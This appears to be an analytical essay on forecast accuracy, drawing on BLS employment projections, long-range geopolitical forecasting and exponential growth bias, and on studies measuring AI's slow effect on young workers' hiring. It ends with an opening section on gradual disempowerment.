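The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that US manufacturing jobs would fall from 14.3 million in 2004 to 13.55 million in 2014. They fell to 12.19 million, according to the Bureau's *Industry Projections Evaluation* for that decade. A naive forecast, which extends the recent past by a simple rule, came much closer at 12.07 million.

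For 2018, by contrast, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecast was closer than the naive one. The Bureau forecast 12.23 million jobs and the naive forecast was 8.61 million, while the Bureau puts the actual number at 12.69 million. The table adds three earlier projections, which the Bureau evaluated under an older classification of industries, and shows yearly percentage growth in manufacturing jobs.

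| Period | Bureau's projection | Naive forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2006 | +0.2 | −0.3 | −1.9 |
| 1998–2008 | +0.3 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| 2000–2010 | +0.6 | +0.4 | −3.9 |
| 2004–2014 | −0.6 | −1.7 | −1.6 |
| 2008–2018 | −0.9 | −4.3 | −0.5 |

In its evaluation of the three earlier sets, the Bureau of Labor Statistics says the naive rule assumes that the growth rate of the previous ten years will continue. The published naive forecast for 2018 is lower than this rule gives. Manufacturing jobs fell by 24 percent between 1998 and 2008, and another fall of 24 percent would have left 10.2 million. That is still about a fifth too low, but closer than the published forecast.

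The Bureau's worst miss was its forecast for 2000–2010. It expected factory jobs to grow by about 6 percent, but they fell by a third. Employment had been fairly stable since the mid-1980s, so extending the trend and expecting normal conditions led to nearly the same wrong forecast. The Energy Information Administration, another government agency, did somewhat better. It projected a decline in all three of the earlier periods, but the actual declines were much steeper.

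The Bureau's projection for 2018 was close to the actual figure, but this is also limited evidence of forecasting skill. Manufacturing employment fell to 11.5 million in 2010, far below the projection, and then partly recovered. The Bureau had predicted in every set of projections since 1996 that the decline would slow or stop, so it was likely to be right eventually.

Other industries show that it isn't safe to extend a trend, or to expect a return to normal, without some reason to think that the trend's causes will last or fade. Jobs in finance, insurance and real estate grew by 3.5 percent a year in the 1990s. The Bureau expected growth to slow to 0.8 percent a year in the next decade, and it slowed to 0.2 percent, so the Bureau was right to expect the trend to fade. Mining jobs had been shrinking by 3 percent a year. The Bureau expected them to shrink more slowly, but they grew by 2.3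 percent a year as oil prices rose and new drilling methods spread.

The Bureau did much better when it knew the causes. Its projections of how fast the labour force aged 25 to 54 would grow were off by an average of 0.1 percentage points a year, compared with 1.2 for the naive forecast. Most people who will be in that age group in ten years are already alive, so forecasters can see a large generation approaching retirement. A naive forecast extends the growth from when that generation was younger.

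The Bureau also defends its manufacturing projections as career advice. It expected manufacturing's share of jobs to fall from 13.8 percent in 2000 to 12.5 percent in 2010 because other industries would grow faster, so the projection probably did not steer people towards factory work. The share actually fell to 9.4 percent, more than three times the projected drop. Knowing the direction might be enough for a student choosing a career, but a town planning its budget would also need to know how large the fall could be.

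### Errors in the same direction

The Bureau of Labor Statistics overestimated total employment growth in seven consecutive projections. The last four rows come from its *Industry Projections* summary, and all figures are in percent per year.

| Period | Projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2006 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 1998–2008 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 2000–2010 | 1.7 | −0.2 |
| 2002–2012 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 2004–2014 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
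| 2006–2016 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 2008–2018 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The simplest test for such a pattern counts the signs of the errors. If a forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low, and each error is independent of the others, the chance that all seven fall on the same side is

2 × (1/2)^7 = 1/64, or about 1.6 percent

By themselves, the seven misses are weak evidence of bias because the errors are not independent. The periods 1996–2006 and 1998–2008 share eight of their ten years, and the recession of 2007–2009 affected most of the rows. At most two of the periods can be chosen without overlap, such as 1996–2006 and 2006–2016, and two independent errors would have the same sign half the time.

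Forecasts for one year ahead provide many more separate errors. An analyst can then divide the average error by its standard error, allowing for autocorrelation, and look for a result above about two. Another common test fits the line

actual = *a* + *b* × forecast

For an unbiased forecast, *a* should be close to 0 and *b* close to 1. A second test is whether anything the forecasters knew at the time predicts their errors. If it does, they could have made a better forecast.

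A run of errors in one direction can be evidence of structural change because forecasters base their models on past relationships. While those relationships hold, forecasts should be sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If a relationship changes, forecasts that rely on the old one will tend to miss in the same direction until someone updates the model.

But an assumption can also bias projections in one direction when there has been no structural change. The Bureau assumes that the economy will not be in recession in the final year of a projection. For 2010 it assumed an unemployment rate of 4.0 percent, the rate at the peak of the previous boom, but the actual rate was 9.6 percent. Economies usually do worse than they do at the peak of a boom, so projections that assume peak conditions will usually be too optimistic.

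Some errors are deliberate. The Bureau suspected that the official population projections were too low, so it compensated by raising its estimates of the share of people who would work or look for work, in order to get the size of the labour force right. The estimated share was too high in all three of the earlier sets, but the projected size of the labour force was close to the actual size.

The manufacturing errors are better evidence of structural change. In 2006 the economy was doing well, and unemployment was lower than the Bureau had assumed. Its projection of annual growth in total employment from 1996 to 2006 was only 0.3 percentage points too high, but its projection for manufacturing was 2.1 points too high. Neither a recession nor general optimism can explain that gap. Something had changed in manufacturing itself, and economists still disagree about how much of the change came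 from trade and how much from productivity.

Data through 2002 were enough to show that the 2000–2010 projection for manufacturing jobs was failing. In the 1990s, yearly growth in these jobs had a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. Suppose an analyst had tracked job growth with a cusum chart, which factory engineers use to keep a running total of deviations from a target. The target would have been the projected growth of 0.6 percent a year, with the usual allowance of 0.5 standard deviations and limit of 5. Jobs fell by 4.8 percent in 2001, which would have brought the total to 2.9. They fell by 7.2 percent in 2002, which would have brought it to 7.4, well past the limit.

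That alarm would not have shown that the jobs were gone for good, because 2001 was also a recession year. This was clearer by 2006, when the country had 4.2 million more jobs than in 2001 but manufacturing had lost another 2.3 million. An analyst who scored only finished projections would have learned much less by then, because the first of these ten-year projections had only just ended. The Bureau had already made four more, from 1998, 2000, 2002 and 2004.

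Forecasters can correct repeated errors before the periods they forecast have ended. The Bureau projected productivity growth of 1.2 percent a year for 1996–2006 and 1.4 percent for 1998–2008, but the actual rates were 3.0 and 2.7 percent. After seeing productivity speed up in the late 1990s, it raised its projection for 2000–2010 to 2.8 percent. The actual rate was 2.5 percent, so the error was 0.3 percentage points, down from 1.8 for 1996–2006. The new projection was slightly too high because the Bureau expected computers and software to keep raising productivity for longer than they did.

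### Borders and nuclear weapons

Very few studies have tested forecasts over 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would become declared nuclear powers, and from 1997 about which borders would change. They chose these subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, because both change rarely and their causes are partly known.

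Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They judged how likely each change was within 5, 10 and 25 years, on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The researchers counted people as experts if they had worked professionally on the subject, and the others were highly educated people with different specialities. Most participants finished the nuclear questions in about an hour.

Tetlock and colleagues scored each answer with the Brier score:

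(probability given − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25, which is very easy to beat when most countries never change.

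The researchers therefore also used two harder standards. The first predicts no change anywhere, and the second assigns every country the average rate of change, which a forecaster in 1988 or 1997 could not have known. Over 25 years, 12 percent of the nuclear questions ended in a change, so the no-change rule scores 0.12 and the average-rate rule scores 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.10. The nuclear experts scored about 0.05.

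| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that ended in a change within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Experts' average Brier score, all periods | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Non-experts' average Brier score, all periods | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Experts' forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 24% |
| Non-experts' forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 45% | 27% |

Nuclear experts were better than non-experts at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and they raised fewer false alarms. On borders, experts did no better than non-experts, though both groups beat the average-rate rule. As the forecast period grew longer, the border forecasts got worse about 2.5 times as fast as the nuclear ones. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the requirements for building a bomb are better understood than the causes of secession. The Bureau's success in forecasting the ageing of the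 labour force fits the same explanation.

The nuclear result rests on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and each counts several times because the researchers asked about different periods and asked about two of the countries in both 1988 and 1997. The significance test treats 126 combinations of country, year and period as separate observations, so it probably makes the experts' advantage look more certain than it is. Only four nuclear experts took part in 1988 and eleven in 1997. The study shows that forecasting skill over 25 years is possible, but it is too small to show how common that skill is.

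Averaging people's forecasts improved accuracy, especially over 25 years, and the average was more accurate than most of the individual forecasters. If one person's estimate is too high and another's is too low for unrelated reasons, the errors partly cancel. But averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. On borders, for example, forecasters on average expected too little change.

Many forecasters also allowed too little for the passage of time. If a country has a 20 percent chance of changing in any five-year period, and the risk stays constant, the chance that it changes within *n* such periods is

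1 − (1 − 0.2)^*n*

That gives 36 percent for ten years and 67 percent for 25. People whose five-year forecast was at least 10 percent usually raised it by less than the formula implies for the longer periods. The nuclear experts came closest to the formula. Anyone who treats a small yearly risk the same way will underestimate the chance that the event happens within a lifetime.

Despite the study's title, most of these events were abrupt. A country tests a bomb or a new state declares independence on a particular day. Tetlock and colleagues call the variables slow-moving because few countries change in any decade. Their results are about predicting rare jumps, so they are only indirect evidence about a steady decline that never produces an event.

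A good record on such questions is also weak evidence that a forecaster is right about disasters that have not happened yet. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave a 5 percent chance of nuclear war within ten years, while non-experts gave 13 percent. No war happened, so the experts scored better. If one had happened, the experts would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 against 0.73 for the non-experts, despite having the best record on proliferation.

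### Exponential growth bias

Even people who expect a trend to continue may misjudge where it leads. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period, and people tend to underestimate the result.

Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) asked people to continue series of numbers and graphs that grew exponentially. Participants greatly underestimated the growth, as if the exponent were only a small fraction of its real size. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* reports that people's answers in such tasks fit a simple model in which they apply a constant growth factor that is too low, and that showing them more of the series did not help.

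Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, presents the 1975 experiment as a case of flawed research. Any task of this kind also has the problem that a few numbers don't determine how a series must continue. Real growth often levels off, so a low answer may be a sensible guess about the world rather than an arithmetic mistake.

Experts face the same uncertainty with real data. Rypdal (2017) found that the record of installed solar and wind power could not show whether growth was exponential or logistic, meaning that it slows as it approaches a ceiling. In logistic growth,

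growth rate = initial rate × (1 − current level ÷ ceiling)

When a technology growing logistically reaches 10 percent of its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by only a tenth, for example from 30 to 27 percent a year. Ordinary variation can easily hide that drop, which makes it hard to distinguish growth that will soon slow much further from growth that will continue at the same rate.

In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) avoided this problem by stating the growth rate, so their questions had a correct answer. In March 2020, they told students at Swiss universities that a country had 974 cases of an infectious disease and asked how many it would have in 30 days. One group read that cases grew by 26 percent a day, and the other read that they doubled every three days, which is almost the same rate. They asked everyone to answer by intuition, without a calculator.

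| | Told the growth rate | Told the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fast growth: correct answer | 999,000 | 997,000 |
| Fast growth: median answer | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Fast growth: share who answered too low | 90% | 67% |
| Slow growth: correct answer | 12,900 | 13,100 |
| Slow growth: median answer | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Slow growth: share who answered too low | 65% | 41% |

In the slower version, cases grew by 9 percent a day, or doubled every eight days. Giving the growth as a doubling time reduced the error in both versions, perhaps because it makes the calculation easier. Few people can work out 1.26^30 in their heads, but many know that ten doublings, which take thirty days at three days each, multiply a number by about a thousand.

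Knowing about the bias was not enough to prevent it. More than 80 percent of each group thought most other participants had answered too low. The students also greatly underestimated the benefit of slowing growth. Cutting growth from the fast rate to the slow one would avoid about 985,000 cases, but the median answers were 8,600 and 82,000.

People can also misjudge growth that has already happened. In a study by Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so their guesses were closer to a straight line than the actual curve was. On average, they underestimated the growth by 45.7 percent.

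How a trend is displayed affects how well people forecast it. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential curves. The error was smaller on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal percentage changes and exponential growth appears as a straight line. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people also did considerably better with a falling series. Population growth, for instance, could be shown as the shrinking area of land per person.

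Exponential growth bias probably explains little about the slowest changes. A quantity that grows 2 percent a year increases by 96 percent in 34 years. Someone who adds 2 percent of the starting amount each year would expect 68 percent, which is too low but not absurdly so. The same shortcut overestimates declines. A town that loses 2 percent of its jobs each year loses half of them in 34 years, but the shortcut gives a loss of 68 percent. The bias matters most when a quantity doubles many times within the forecast period, which is a concern for some forecasts about AI.

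### Better forecasting practice

Forecasters could publish the naive forecast next to their own and explain why they expect something different. For 2018, the Bureau's forecast was 3.6 million jobs higher than the naive one. A reader who saw both would know how much the difference depended on whether the decline slowed, and could look for evidence that it would. The average of the two forecasts would have missed by 5 percent in 2014 and by 18 percent in 2018. That is not very accurate, but it would have avoided the larger of the two errors in both years, and nobody would have had to know in advance which forecast to trust.

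A forecast also needs a number, a date, a probability and a named source of data, or nobody can score it later. *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a review of past attempts, found that many long-range forecasts were too vague to judge and that few stated the forecaster's confidence. Open Philanthropy, the funder that published the review, adds that a government agency may no longer measure the quantity reliably by the time the forecast falls due.

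The Bureau did not evaluate its occupational projections for 2006, 2008 and 2010 because the official list of occupations had changed too much. For industries, it converted new figures back to the old categories using data from March 2001, when it had classified jobs both ways. Agencies that change a classification can keep later figures comparable by using both versions for a while, as scientists do when they replace an instrument.

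Ten years is too long to wait to learn how accurate a forecast is. If it gives a figure for every year, people can check the direction of its errors each year, and a cusum (cumulative sum) chart can show when the errors have added up to more than chance would explain. Someone then has to find out whether the cause is a temporary shock, an assumption built into the forecast or a change in how the system works.

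Past errors can also show how wide a range to put around the next forecast. By 2009, readers of the Bureau's projection of 12.23 million manufacturing jobs for 2018 could also know that its projection for 1996–2006 had missed by 2.1 percentage points a year. An error of that size in either direction, compounded over ten years, gives a range of about 10 to 15 million jobs. Publishing such a wide range would have been awkward, but readers would have seen that the Bureau could not rule out either a recovery or the loss of another quarter of the country's factory jobs.

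## Measuring slow AI-driven change in work

AI could greatly reduce the number of people in office jobs without any layoffs, because employers can leave posts empty when people retire or move on, and hire fewer new graduates. Much of the long decline in American factory work happened this way, as fewer young men entered the industry. Nobody counts the jobs that employers never offer, although governments carefully count layoffs and unemployed people.

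Payroll records suggest that AI has begun to change work for young Americans in the occupations most exposed to it. Figures for the whole workforce show little change, and researchers disagree about how far AI is responsible.

### How a hiring cut reaches the totals

Hiring is a flow into the stock of employed people, so a cut in hiring takes years to have its full effect on employment. Suppose an occupation employs 100,000 people, who all start at 22 and stay for 40 years. Each year 2,500 people retire and employers hire 2,500 beginners. Employers then cut hiring permanently by 20 percent, to 2,000 a year.

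| Years after the cut | New hires | Workers aged 22–25 | All workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20% | −5% | −0.5% |
| 4 | −20% | −20% | −2% |
| 10 | −20% | −20% | −5% |
| 40 | −20% | −20% | −20% |

The full drop appears in hiring in the first year and in the number of young workers in the fourth. It takes 40 years to appear in total employment, which falls by only 500 jobs a year without anyone losing a job.

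Growth in an occupation can hide even that decline. If the occupation had been growing by 1 percent a year, employers would have needed 3,500 beginners in the first year to replace 2,500 retirees and fill 1,000 new posts. If they hired 20 percent fewer beginners, or 2,800, total employment would still grow by 0.3 percent. People also enter and leave occupations in mid-career, and employers can cut those hires too. Total employment would therefore usually respond faster than in this example, but it would still be the last measure to respond.

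Unemployment may not rise either. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, explain that US statistics generally count people without work as unemployed only if they have actively looked for work in the previous four weeks. A graduate who hoped to be an analyst but works in a shop counts as employed.

Unemployment benefit claims miss even more, because people usually need a record of earnings to qualify. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses these claims to follow AI-related job loss in California. This is a sensible way to look for layoffs, but it would not include a graduate who never got a first job.

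### The missing white-collar jobs

One way to count jobs that never existed is to compare employment with the level that an earlier trend predicts. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, did this for American white-collar work. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend, there would be about 33.4 million such jobs today. There are about 31.9 million, a gap of 1.5 million, or 4.5 percent. The researchers wrote that the missing workers had not lost their jobs: "They're not being hired in the first place."

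White-collar employment has also fallen outright, by about 700,000 jobs since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million. That loss, roughly 0.6 percent a year, is far below the 2 to 3 percent at which David Rejeski guessed that slow changes start to attract attention.

The fall of 700,000 is the firmest part of the result because it doesn't depend on a trend line. If white-collar employment was still on its earlier trend in April 2023, the other 800,000 missing jobs are growth that was expected from that trend but didn't happen. That 800,000 would change if a different trend line were used.

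Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* extended the 2015–2019 trend instead and found a gap twice as large. Employment in finance, insurance, information, professional services and business services grew by 1.9 percent a year in that period. By early 2026, it was about 3 million jobs, or 8 percent, below that trend. These industries employ a few million more people than the Burning Glass group, so the two estimates differ in more than the choice of trend.

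The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed growth rate, though. Levanon's figures imply that the projected path rises from about 33.4 million jobs at the end of 2019 to 37.5 million in early 2026. If the assumed growth were 1.2 percent a year instead of 1.9, the gap would shrink to about 1.5 million jobs, and at 0.5 percent it would disappear. A trend based on 2015–2019 is probably too steep because the economy was expanding throughout those years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics overestimated job growth for the same reason when it assumed boom conditions. The years 2005–2019 include a deep recession as well as two expansions, so they are a safer guide. But no past trend accounts for changes unrelated to AI, such as slower growth in the working-age population.

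The Burning Glass researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. If firms hired too many people in 2021 and 2022, employment should have risen above its trend and then fallen back to it. Levanon rejects this explanation because employment only just reached the trend in late 2022 and has since fallen further and further below it. The information industry, the closest to tech, accounts for less than a tenth of the gap.

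That argument also depends on the steep line. Against a path that rises by 1.2 percent a year, employment in late 2022 would have been about 700,000 above normal, which is consistent with over-hiring. But over-hiring would explain only the return to the path, not why employment then went 1.5 million below it, unless firms overcorrected.

The Burning Glass study also found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed. That average is a poor baseline because it begins during the hiring boom and includes the low year itself. For example, if entry-level jobs made up 30 percent of postings for four years and 27 percent in the fifth, the fifth year would be 8 percent below the five-year average of 29.4 percent, but 10 percent below the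 original level.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) compare workers with one another rather than extending a trend. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using ratings of how far language models could automate each occupation's tasks. They used November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, as their baseline.

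Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10 percent in the other three. The shortfall is

1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.19

so young workers' employment in exposed occupations is 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace. The same measure stood at 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The shortfall came from hiring. After 2022, a gap opened between the rates at which employers hired young workers into the most and least exposed occupations. Young workers also became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base pay followed much the same trend in exposed and unexposed jobs, so anyone watching only salaries would have missed the change. The pay records leave out bonuses and shares, however.

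Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these descriptive facts and do not claim that AI caused them. They tested several other explanations, mostly by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. For young workers, growth was about 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed group. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed that figure, but the sensitivity measure relies on older data and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not suit office work. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations also made little difference, which counts against the idea that this is just a tech slump.

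Adjusting for education makes a bigger difference. When the researchers accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to 9 points. In a second sample it fell to 6 points, a gap that could be due to chance. These results are hard to interpret because exposure and education go together. In the least exposed group, no occupation has more than 35 percent graduates. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. But if something else hurt recent graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to the truth.

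Exposed occupations had also followed a different path before ChatGPT. Compared with the least exposed group, they gained about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then lost about 30, ending about 17 points below where they started. A comparison starting in 2020 would exaggerate the loss because it would include the reversal of the pandemic boom, so the years before the pandemic are a much fairer baseline. The decline continued for more than three years after the boom's gains had disappeared, so a return to normal cannot be the whole explanation.

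The evidence pointing most directly to AI comes from how people use it. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, publishes the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude by task and by whether the user hands the task over or works on it with the model. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over. A one-standard-deviation increase in that kind of use was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. Occupations where people mostly use Claude to assist their work showed no such decline. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce that pattern.

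The 19 percent figure should not be applied to the whole country. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, young workers' employment grew only 2.2 points more slowly in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, and the difference could be due to chance. The ADP payroll sample showed a gap of 13.2 points over the same period. The two sources show similar gaps in professional services, information and finance, at 21 and 23 points. Their results differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs for young people growing much faster than others. Revised population weights in the survey may explain some of the difference between the sources. The ADP sample also includes few very small firms, and young people may be finding jobs at new businesses that it misses.

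### Studies that find little effect

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, has repeatedly found no sign of large-scale disruption. Two of its researchers and their colleagues describe in a Brookings article how they measured changes in the occupational mix, the share of all workers in each occupation. If AI were automating jobs at scale, the occupations most at risk should shrink as a share of the total. Fortune reported in early 2026 that the mix was not changing fast enough to suggest a massive shift and that people from exposed occupations were not staying unemployed for longer. The lab's 14 October 2026 update again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

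This is compatible with a large loss among the young. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups. The difference between an 11 percent fall and a 10 percent rise is 21 percent of their original number, so the missing jobs come to at most

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21 = 0.012

or 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample. Ordinary change in the occupational mix can easily hide that. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread job loss either. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample. The Yale results are good evidence against mass displacement, but they would look much the same if employers were closing off entry to these careers.

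Fairlie and Wu looked directly at recent graduates, the group that should suffer first. They used the government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers. They compared summers because unemployment among recent graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year. They found no spike, and no significant increase compared with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. Including graduates who said they wanted a job but were not searching added nearly two points to the rate, but this wider rate had not risen significantly either.

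The payroll data suggest one reason. An 11 percent fall among 57 percent of young workers, combined with a 10 percent rise among the other 43 percent, gives an overall decline of only about 2 percent. Many young people were evidently working, but in different occupations from those an earlier cohort would have entered. Fairlie and Wu's baseline, which they chose to avoid the worst of the pandemic, also includes three summers after ChatGPT's release out of four. It would therefore already contain part of any slow rise that began in 2023, making such a rise much harder to see than a jump in 2026.

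Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, present a more serious challenge to the idea that AI caused the decline. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that AI was likely to affect early, including software developers, office clerks and journalists. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation. They could then compare people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with similar ones that had not:

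effect = change among adopters − change among non-adopters

If adopters and non-adopters both lost 8 percent of their young staff, for instance, the estimated effect of adoption would be zero, and something else would have to explain the loss.

Young people's employment in exposed occupations had also declined in Denmark, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Chatbots had no detectable effect on average earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2 percent.

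This method can miss an effect that reaches both groups. Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40 percent of workers had used them at work. Whether or not a firm has adopted AI, it might postpone hiring because its managers expect the technology to improve. An adopter might also win business from a rival, which then hires fewer people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise similar objections to studies that compare adopters with non-adopters.

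The Danish records also stop in December 2024, when most people used AI as a chatbot and not as an agent that could complete a long task alone. The American gap has widened since then. The Danish study is good evidence that chatbots were not replacing young workers at the workplaces that adopted them in 2023 and 2024, but it does not show what has happened as AI has improved. Together, the studies make it likely that AI now contributes to weak hiring of young Americans in private-sector office work, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

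The Danish survey did find changes in what people do at work. About 17 percent of chatbot users whose employers promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8 percent of other users. Most users (85 percent) spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. Job content may therefore show change earlier than pay or hours, but few official statistics describe it.

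### Use, output and labour's share

Measures of AI use should change before employment does. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. But a business can truthfully report that it has no AI programme even when many of its staff use chatbots. At the Danish workplaces without a programme, two-fifths of staff use them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that several official sources, including this survey, either don't record workers' age and occupation or are too imprecise to show trends for small groups.

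A yes-or-no measure of use also misses increases in how often people use AI. At Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained people to use them, 93 percent of workers had tried one at work, but only 28 percent used one daily. Daily use could more than triple while the share who had tried a chatbot barely changed. Adoption would look complete just as people began to depend on AI, so surveys need to ask how often people use it and for what.

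The Anthropic Economic Index is more detailed. It could show AI shifting from helping workers to doing their tasks, which should come before a change in jobs. But it covers only one company's products, and its coverage has changed. The March 2025 release included only Anthropic's consumer app, while later releases added businesses that connect their own software to Claude. If the share of fully delegated tasks rises between releases, the new customers may have caused the increase, just as a new instrument can create a false trend. Publishing the consumer figures separately would keep the series comparable. Shares also don't measure quantity, since the amount of every task could double without changing any of the shares.

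Activity can grow much faster than finished work. Suppose AI triples the amount of code that developers write but raises the number of software releases by only half, so that each release takes twice as much code. Review, testing and decisions about what to build may be holding releases back. If people do most of that work, employers still need them, and coding activity alone would greatly exaggerate how much human work AI has replaced. A narrowing gap between coding activity and releases could be an early sign that AI is taking over those steps too.

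Labour's share of income measures how much of what an economy produces goes to workers:

labour's share = pay per worker ÷ output per worker

Suppose an office of 100 people produces $10 million a year and pays them $60,000 each, so labour's share is 60 percent. After a hiring freeze, 95 people produce $10.5 million and their pay rises by 3 percent. Labour's share falls to about 56 percent, although nobody lost a job and everyone who stayed got a raise. Levanon reports that output kept growing in the white-collar industries while employment stalled, which would lower labour's share there unless pay rose enough to offset this.

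Labour's share of income is a valuable indicator because it captures income lost through either fewer jobs or lower pay. It is also slow and hard to interpret. The US share was already drifting down before generative AI, and it changes with recessions, profits and the mix of industries. If AI lowered the share by 0.1 percentage points a year, and the share varied around its trend with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the formula for yearly readings gives a detection time of about 15 years. Detection would probably take longer in practice, because one bad year for labour's share tends to follow another.

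### Comparing the indicators

An indicator of slow change should move early, be hard for other changes to mask, and have data from before the change began. No available measure does well on all three.

| Indicator | Leads or lags | What could hide a loss | Baseline from before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Lags | Young people who take other work, study or stop searching | Long |
| Benefit claims | Lags | Jobs that employers never offered | Long |
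| Total white-collar jobs | Lags | Experienced staff who stay; growth in other occupations | Long, but the result depends on the chosen trend |
| Occupational mix | Lags | Losses among the young within an occupation | Long |
| Entry-level job postings | Leads | Advertisements for jobs that firms don't fill | From 2021 in the Burning Glass study |
| Hiring of young people in exposed occupations | Leads | Jobs at firms outside the sample | From 2018 in ADP's records |
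| Business adoption | Leads | Use that employers don't know about | Little on generative AI |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Leads | Use of other companies' AI | None |
| Labour's share of income | Lags | Recessions, profits and changes between industries | Long |

Hiring of young people in exposed occupations is the best early indicator of the nine. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* now tracks young workers' employment in these occupations using ADP's data, with monthly updates. Job postings appear even sooner but have become less reliable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that generative AI can lead employers to advertise more jobs while being less intent on filling them.

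An early indicator can also give a false alarm. Employers cut hiring first in an ordinary downturn too, and young people suffer most because they depend on new vacancies. Comparing young workers in exposed and unexposed occupations reduces that risk, and comparing young workers with older ones in the same occupations reduces it further. If hiring recovers in unexposed jobs but not in exposed ones, a downturn is a less convincing explanation.

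The slower measures are still needed to show whether a fall in hiring turns into a lasting loss. A 20 percent cut in hiring that lasts one year removes 500 jobs from the imaginary occupation of 100,000, and employers could make that up the following year. If the cut lasts ten years, the occupation is missing 5,000 people who would by then have had up to a decade of experience, and employers can't quickly replace them.

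Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal source would be frequent records of everyone's employment, with age and occupation. Denmark already comes close, because its tax authorities have monthly records of every employee's pay, hours and occupation going back to 2008. Researchers there can compare today's young workers with those from the almost fifteen years before ChatGPT.

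## Measuring slow AI-driven shifts in power

A government that needs its people's taxes and labour has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. Researchers concerned about gradual disempowerment fear that AI will slowly remove such reasons. A loss of influence is harder to measure than a fall in hiring because it doesn't show up in payroll data. People who hand work to a machine also often gain control over their lives, so handing over work isn't in itself evidence of lost influence.

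### Why institutions might stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the claim that modern institutions serve people tolerably well, both because people pressure them by voting, striking or spending their money elsewhere and because institutions can't operate without human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If AI does the work instead, the dependence weakens. Deliberate pressure weakens too, since a strike does little harm to an employer who can replace the strikers with machines.

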